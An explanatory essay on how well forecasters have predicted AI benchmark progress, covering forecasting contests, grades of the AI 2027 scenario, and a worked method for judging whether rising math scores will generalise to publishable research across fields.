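Forecasts about driverless cars and radiologists overestimated how quickly AI would progress. Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI test results, and most of those forecasts were too low. These numerical forecasts are better evidence than famous quotations because the organisers fixed the question and the deadline before anyone knew the answer.

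### The MATH contest

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. One question was about MATH, the group's own set of math competition problems, of which the best system could then solve 6.9%. Forecasters had to predict the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

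| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had assigned extremely low probabilities to the actual MATH and MMLU results. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast.

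The 50.3% came from Google's language model Minerva, which Google published the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The outcome at a single deadline can therefore be misleading. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that it would exceed 50.3%, even with four more years of progress.

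Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but probably not the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have fallen above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Machine learning researchers might have done no better. Steinhardt found no forecasts they had registered in advance, but at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

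Some forecasters did much better the next year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of the range he had predicted in July 2022. His MMLU forecast was slightly low but also reasonable. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt acknowledges that two questions are a small sample, but the results suggest that forecasters can correct a tendency to underestimate progress.

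### The persuasion tournament and the expert panel

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions of many kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four outcomes that later happened:

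| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, but events that unlikely do sometimes happen, so the result alone does not prove their forecast wrong. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But AI scores on different tests tend to rise together, so one mistake about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four misses.

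The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. The low AI forecasts therefore did not come from a general reluctance to predict technological progress.

Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual participants also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy, but there was no evidence that the combined forecasts beat the algorithm. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours extending the trend. Even so, people who replace a trend with their own judgement do not necessarily make better forecasts.

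The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, produced two more forecasts that look low. One was the panel's median forecast of 14% for the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on an earlier set of problems. The sets may differ in difficulty, and the earlier problems were more likely to have leaked into training data, so this comparison doesn't establish whether the forecast was too low.

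The panel also expected the best 80% time horizon to be about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. By May, the best was already 3 hours 6 minutes. Another 10% of growth would take about 17 days at METR's post-2023 rate and 26 days at its slowest published rate, so the forecast would be too low unless progress almost stopped. However, METR changed its tasks in November, so the official answer could depend on which version the question uses.

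Individual forecasters had similar trouble. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its writer predicted the year's 50% horizon in mid-January and considered the forecast clearly too conservative by early March.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of rapid AI progress, overestimated how much AI would advance in 2025. Published in April of that year, it describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

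*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. It estimated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 100% means reality kept up with the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65%.

| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
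| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |

At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The start of 2027 is 21 months after the scenario's publication, so its events would arrive after about 32 months, in December 2027. Events from the end of 2027 would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted dates are later than these, by about half a year for the start of 2027 and about a year for the end.

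The 65% figure depends on how they combined the predictions. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the two men consider less important than what AI can do. They also had to choose between two versions of their time-horizon forecast. METR's 80% horizon grew at 104% of the pace in their model's forecast but at 66% of the pace on the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

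The prediction of how much AI would speed up AI companies' software research did especially badly. After METR's first developer trial, the authors decided that the speed-up at the start of 2025 had been smaller than they had assumed. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, said there had been real progress during the year and that the grade was arguably too harsh.

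By July 2026, a preliminary analysis had led Lifland and Kokotajlo to raise their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had removed some of the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase does not come only from faster progress. Their largest error was about public concern over AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as the scenario had described.

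Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their view again in November because of METR's review of Anthropic's research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that if METR was right about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. They all now thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

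This revision relies heavily on one uncertain estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the redacted report "is missing too much". Naam reached the opposite conclusion using OpenAI's internal data for June to October, which showed that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time had grown much more slowly than in the scenario. In November 2026, AI progress was ahead of *AI 2027* on one measure and behind it on another.

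*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely single year for superintelligence, though people often treat it as a prediction that superintelligence would probably arrive by then. Its median forecasts were later, which made it more likely than not that events would take longer. A pace below 100% of the scenario's is therefore roughly what those forecasts implied, but it is still a good reason not to plan around the scenario's dates as if they were the central estimate.

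### Benchmark scores and practical effects

Forecasters might underestimate benchmark scores but overestimate practical effects, since a model can pass a test long before it is useful at work. A survey by the newsletter AI Digest asked about both. Its 421 forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results:

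| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
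| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasts for most of the benchmarks were close. For SWE-bench, the survey's 88% and the 85% in *AI 2027* were too high, possibly in part because some of the test's questions were faulty. Epoch AI doubted this explanation because earlier estimates put the error rate at 5% to 10%, but OpenAI's later audit implied that the highest fair score was about 84%.

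The revenue forecast was too low, which is the opposite of the error the idea predicts. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the result. Revenue is an imperfect measure of practical effects, since customers may pay for tools that save them little time, but the underestimate is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to overestimate AI's commercial success.

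Across the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's first round, the four in the tournament and the five in this survey, forecasters underestimated progress on 11 of 13. If the tests were independent and forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least 11 would be too low only about 1% of the time. But MATH and MMLU appear in both of the earlier contests, the same models improved on many of the tests, and the forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. The results suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate progress, but 13 tests with this much overlap are weak evidence about forecasts in general.

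*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite error, with forecasters expecting faster progress than occurred. The direction of the error may depend on the period, the questions and the forecasters, as it did when superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts.

The evidence on practical effects is too mixed to support the second half of the idea. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern, and the developers in METR's study overestimated how much time AI saved them. The AI Digest forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which it did. These results cover spending, opinion, working speed and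 a company's own judgement, so an average of them would mean little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Accurate benchmark forecasts also do not show who is right about general capability. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean for real work. The low forecasts are evidence about extrapolating trends in scores, but not about whether the tests measure broad skills.

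### The AI effect

Once a machine can do a task, people often stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence. This is called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example, since many people thought it required general intelligence until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

People had a good reason to change their test of machine intelligence after Deep Blue won at chess, since Deep Blue was a narrow system. Changing a test is justified when someone learns that systems can pass it without the ability it is meant to measure, or that its questions are faulty. The fact that a machine has passed is not enough reason to dismiss the result.

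Critics who dismiss a benchmark success can check their consistency by asking how they treated earlier failures. If narrow and broad systems are equally likely to pass a test, they are also equally likely to fail it, so neither result is evidence for or against general capability. Someone who cited low MATH scores as proof that language models could not reason therefore needs to explain what has changed before calling high scores irrelevant.

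Setting the rules in advance also helps. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, but the rules for Metaculus' forecasting question had excluded calculators since early 2022. As a commenter on Steinhardt's 2023 post explained, some competition problems become easy if a program can try 1,000 possible answers. Because the rule came first, nobody could have invented it to explain away GPT-4's score. ARC Prize had also set out its position in advance, so its caution about GPT-6 Astra's score did not change the standard after the fact.

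The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025. That was a poor forecast whether or not winning gold requires general intelligence, and it remains one even if there are good reasons to switch to a different test.

### Dismissing a forecast because earlier ones failed

People have wrongly predicted human-level AI since the 1950s. That record is weaker evidence against new forecasts than it seems, though some sceptics reject them because of it.

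Suppose that human-level AI will arrive in year 100, and that every year someone predicts that it will arrive within ten years. The forecasts from years 1 to 89 will all fail, and those from years 90 to 99 will all succeed. In year 95, a sceptic can point to 84 failed forecasts, but that year's forecast is right. If an event can happen only once, every forecast that it is near will be wrong except those made shortly before it happens.

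In this example, people make the same prediction every year, so their forecasts provide no evidence about when AI will arrive. A sceptic can reasonably ignore them, but that isn't a reason to believe the opposite. Any estimate of the date has to rest on other evidence.

A new forecast may also rest on different evidence. The Georgetown researchers had one prepared demonstration, while someone who extends METR's trend has years of measurements. The trend might not continue or apply outside software, but the weaknesses of the 1954 demonstration are not evidence of that. A critic has to identify a problem with the new forecast itself, such as contaminated scores or the lack of evidence about long tasks.

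Dismissing a forecast because earlier ones failed is itself an extrapolation. It assumes that whatever made those forecasts wrong will make this one wrong too, and that assumption needs as much support as any other trend. Concluding from the MATH contest that every AI forecast is too slow needs the same support. Raising the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 for that reason would have made it less accurate, because it was already too high.

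## How to judge whether a trend will generalise

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level math problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if half the original problems had been impossible, a model that scored 5% on the full set would have scored only about 10% on the solvable half.

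Most people find mathematics very difficult, so a model that can do it at research level may seem close to artificial general intelligence, as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) points out. A more modest forecast is that AI will soon be good at research in general. A forecaster can test it as follows:

1. Name the target tasks and a date.
2. Compare the demands of those tasks with the demands of the test.
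3. Predict scores on held-out tasks, which played no part in training the model or making the forecast, before looking at the results.
4. Check results in the target domain.
5. State what would change the forecast.

The order matters because someone who looks at the results first can choose a target to suit them.

### Naming the target

Nobody can score a forecast of "broad research ability", because people will disagree about whether it has come true. The forecast needs tasks, a standard and a deadline. For example:

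By the end of 2028, a single AI system will be able to do publishable research in at least four of five fields: mathematics, machine learning, economics, genetics and climate science. In each field, the system gets 20 broad topics, a computer and existing data. For each topic, it has to choose a question, investigate it and write a paper without human help. It succeeds in a field if specialists who don't know who wrote the papers would accept at least half of them for a good journal.

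This target leaves out laboratory work, so it is easier than research as a whole. It also counts every attempt, which prevents a company from meeting it with a few selected successes.

### Comparing the demands

A demand profile lists the abilities a task requires and how much of each. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduced a method for producing such profiles called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). ADeLe rates each test question on 18 scales. Some scales cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning or judging whether one's own answer is right. Others cover knowledge of particular fields, or features that make any question harder, such as its length. A rating of 0 means the question doesn't need the ability, and 5 or more means it needs a great deal. A language model assigns the ratings by following a written description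 of each level.

The researchers measure a model's ability on one scale by looking at how its success rate falls as the demand rises and finding the level at which it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon is similar, but task length is the only demand. To predict the result on a new question, the researchers use a separate program, called an assessor, which learns from the model's record on other questions how success depends on the ratings. It then estimates the chance of a correct answer from the new question's profile, even if the question comes from a benchmark the model has never attempted.

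Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models. Programs that used these ratings, called assessors, predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would answer a question correctly. They also beat programs that worked from the text of the question, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. However, the 88% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success is right 80% of the time.

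Suppose a model's ability is 5 in mathematical reasoning and 2 in judging its own work. A competition problem might require 5 in reasoning and 1 in judgment, and a research project 4 and 5. The model will probably fail at the project, even though the mathematics is easier. A forecaster who looked only at math scores would expect it to succeed.

ADeLe's questions are much shorter than a research project, so a forecaster has to rely partly on judgement to make the comparison. The table includes FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems.

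| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős | Target projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | Test designers | Mathematicians | The AI system |
| Known answer | Yes | No | No |
| Who or what checks the result | A program | A program | Specialists |
| Fields | Mathematics | Parts of mathematics | Five fields |
| Incomplete or unreliable data | No | No | Often |

Tier 4 differs from the target in every row. Two of the differences, the choice of question and the checking, also affect training, because developers can most easily train models on problems that a program can check.

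### How abilities combine

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a demand profile as the requirements that a fully competent solver must meet. But a forecaster also needs to know what happens when a model meets only some of them. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already assumes an answer to this question, usually without stating it. Someone who uses an ordinary average, for example, assumes that every question is equally informative and that mistakes are random.

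Jo and Wilson borrow cognitive diagnostic models from educational testing. These models explicitly list the skills each question tests. One version assumes that a test-taker needs all the listed skills to answer correctly, and another assumes that any one of them is enough. Both allow for slips, when someone with the necessary skills gets the question wrong, and for lucky guesses.

Suppose research draws on two skills, proving theorems and choosing worthwhile questions, and an AI system can only prove theorems. Suppose also that a system fails 10% of the time when it has the skills a task requires, and succeeds by luck 5% of the time when it doesn't. This system would then succeed 90% of the time if either skill were enough, but only 5% of the time if research required both, so the same FrontierMath score is consistent with opposite forecasts. For the target above, requiring both is more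 realistic, because a correct proof of something nobody cares about isn't publishable. If a mathematician chose the questions, the system's missing skill would matter much less.

Jo and Wilson also warn that these models came from research on people, whose mistakes are closer to random. An AI model's score can shift systematically with its settings, the earlier conversation or the wording of a question.

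### Predicting the Erdős results

Zhu tested how well other benchmarks predicted a hidden one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) allows a harder version of that test within mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. For the benchmark, Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult ones that were still open in August 2026, including a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

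A forecaster who treated the Tier 4 score as a measure of general mathematical research ability might have predicted 50%. Another could have started from Bloom's estimate that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this quality. Four solved problems and 68 unsolved ones would give a prediction of about 6%, though this is rough because nobody knows how many attempts those solutions took.

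GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. Because the evaluators had underestimated its prices, its unsuccessful attempts used at least $545 each, so a tight budget was not the only reason they failed. Astra solved three more problems in further attempts, often with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

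The low score counts against the 50% forecast, but it doesn't mean Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 was false. Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty, and mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades. Writing a proof in Lean also takes work that an ordinary paper doesn't require. An OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem with an 18-page written proof, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

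The two solutions are also strong evidence of real skill. Nobody had published a proof of either result, so Astra could not have memorised one, and a program checked both solutions. But the benchmark covers only some areas of mathematics. Seven of its problems concern the same kind of number set, so one new idea might solve several of them.

Astra's 3% score soon became a poor guide to what AI could do with more resources. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That total includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it isn't comparable with that score. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

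### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They form 372 families of related results, in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science. The manuscripts are evidence from actual research, but companies choose what to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, give five reasons why such announcements are hard to interpret: companies may not disclose failures, costs or human help; a solution may already exist in the literature; and nobody has given other models the same problems.

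OpenAI disclosed that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family settled one problem and every result were correct, the success rate would be about 9%. But some families report only partial progress. OpenAI also did not publish the problems on which the model failed, so outsiders can't tell whether it solved the hard problems or mostly the easy ones.

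Each result took only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average. OpenAI said almost every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it did not release the prompts. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can replicate the results with the model.

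A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others. We can infer little about the true error rate from three withdrawals out of 722 when specialists have read only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

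Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof does not guarantee that the written argument is right, because the two may be different proofs. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Hansen still thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence against the model's mathematical skill.

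The same article reports that OpenAI has claimed a result on another famous problem, about Yang-Mills theory in physics, but has not released the 1,147-page proof. A forecaster shouldn't count that result until others can check it.

Mathematicians also disagreed about the manuscripts' value as research. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked the start of a new era. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had chosen some of its own problems, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If the suspicion is correct, the release is evidence that the model can choose its own problems, an ability that neither of the FrontierMath benchmarks measures. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right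 question is often the harder part of mathematical research.

### Results outside mathematics

The target covers five fields, so even a perfect record in mathematics would meet it in only one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on machine-learning research by giving them the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

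The engineering suggests skill beyond mathematics, but the rejections suggest that this skill was not enough to produce acceptable research. Two cases are too few to determine a success rate. Agents that produced acceptable research half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time, while agents that succeeded only 10% of the time would fail twice in a row 81% of the time. The two failures therefore favour the lower rate by about three to one. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach, and newer models may do better.

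AI companies should be among the first to benefit if AI becomes good at research, since they can use their models before anyone else. Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of development. This is compatible with METR's estimate that the company's benchmark index was rising almost twice as fast as before, because such an index can rise faster than development as a whole.

Doubling the pace is also a demanding standard. Suppose only researchers' time limits progress. If AI did half of their work instantly and left the rest unchanged, progress would be twice as fast (1 ÷ 0.5). If it did 40%, progress would be 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). The absence of a sustained doubling is therefore evidence against the claim that AI already does most of the research at Anthropic, but not against the claim that it does a large part.

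### Updating the four steps

A forecaster can now estimate the chance that the rise in math scores leads to the target. This requires a probability for each of the four steps, given that the earlier ones hold:

- Score to skill: the Tier 4 score reflects real skill at solving hard math problems.
- One skill to many: the methods that produced this skill also work for well-defined problems in the other fields.
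- Present to future: progress continues fast enough to reach the required level by the end of 2028.
- Test tasks to real work: systems that can solve such problems can also choose questions and produce publishable papers.

Bayes' rule is easier to apply with odds. The forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the step holds than if it fails. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become 28 to 3, or a probability of 0.90. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

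| Step | Before | Main evidence | Likelihood ratio | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score to skill | 0.7 | Astra solved two open problems, and a program checked the proofs | 4 | 0.9 |
| One skill to many | 0.5 | Agents did the engineering for machine-learning research | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Present to future | 0.5 | 17 Erdős problems solved by late October, but no sustained doubling at Anthropic | 1.5 | 0.6 |
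| Test tasks to real work | 0.6 | Original authors rejected both machine-learning results, and some manuscripts were hard to read | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The chance that all four steps hold rises from about 10% to about 16%:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.162

Most of the increase comes from the step from score to skill, and little doubt remains about that step. Further proofs can't raise the result much, because even certainty about the mathematical skill would bring it only to 18%. Evidence about the other fields or about whole projects could change it far more. For example, if the probability for real work rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the result would be about 26%.

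### Why such products can be too low

Multiplying plausible estimates can also give a forecaster an answer that is much too low. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but using 50% for every stage was a weakness. A candidate who survives the first three stages has probably turned out to be stronger than expected, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be higher. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

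The same problem arises with AI if the steps have a common cause. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. If current methods generalise easily, each of the last three steps has a 90% chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 30% chance. Each step considered alone has a 60% chance. Someone who treats them as independent calculates

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

but the correct chance is the average of the two possibilities:

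(0.9³ + 0.3³) ÷ 2 = 0.378

The forecaster can get the correct answer by asking how likely each step is once the earlier ones have held. If the first step holds, that is evidence that current methods generalise easily, so the chance of the second rises to 75%. If the second also holds, the chance of the third rises to 84%. Multiplying 0.6, 0.75 and 0.84 gives 0.378 again. The 16% calculated above is therefore right only if 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 already assume that the earlier steps have held. A forecaster who had estimated each step separately would have to raise the later estimates.

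The product also leaves out other routes to the target. Skill in mathematics might not carry over to genetics, for instance, but developers could train a model on genetics directly, or someone could invent a better way to learn from few examples. If there is a 10% chance of reaching the target by another route when the four steps don't all hold, the total is

0.162 + (0.838 × 0.10) = 0.246

or about 25%. This is the number to use as a forecast of the target. The 16% answers the narrower question of whether the rise in math scores will lead there.

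It helps to estimate the overall probability directly before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the direct estimate is 50% and the product is 16%, one of them must be wrong, and comparing them can help to show which. The number of steps needs checking too. Dividing one step into five and giving each part a cautious 80% lowers that step's probability to 33%, even if it was nearly certain. Leaving out a necessary step makes the forecast too high.

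### Deciding what would change the forecast

The target date is more than two years away, so the forecaster also needs questions with earlier answers. These are examples for the end of 2027, with invented probabilities:

| Event by the end of 2027 | Probability | Effect on the 25% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under Epoch AI's usual limits, one model solves at least five Erdős problems that were still open on 29 October 2026 | 70% | Raise slightly |
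| OpenAI has withdrawn more than 5% of the 722 manuscripts | 20% | Lower |
| In a published study of at least ten AI-run machine-learning projects, specialists accept at least a third | 30% | Raise considerably |
| A major AI company reports a sustained doubling of its pace of development | 40% | Raise |

The question about Erdős problems excludes those already solved because later models may be trained on their solutions. The study of machine-learning projects should have the largest effect because it would test the weakest step directly. A randomised comparison with human researchers would be even better.

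Writing down these effects in advance commits the forecaster to revising the estimate in either direction. A forecaster who would raise it if the specialists accepted the projects has to lower it at least a little if the specialists reject nearly all of them in a proper study.

### The Brier score

Once the answers are known, the forecaster can use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

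Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the score they should expect is

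*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

They can't change the last term, and the squared difference is smallest when *p* equals *q*. So exaggerating to get attention, or retreating to 50% to avoid embarrassment, makes the expected score worse.

Suppose a model solves the five Erdős problems and none of the other three events happens. The forecasts in the table then score

(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4²) ÷ 4 = 0.095

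which is much better than 0.25. An enthusiast who gave 90% to every event except the withdrawals, and 5% to those, would score about 0.41. Four questions are too few to establish who is the better forecaster, particularly when one surprise could affect several of them. The 25% forecast for 2028 will reveal even less by itself. It will score 0.06 if the target is missed and 0.56 if an AI system meets it, but a good forecaster should expect one in four such forecasts to come true.
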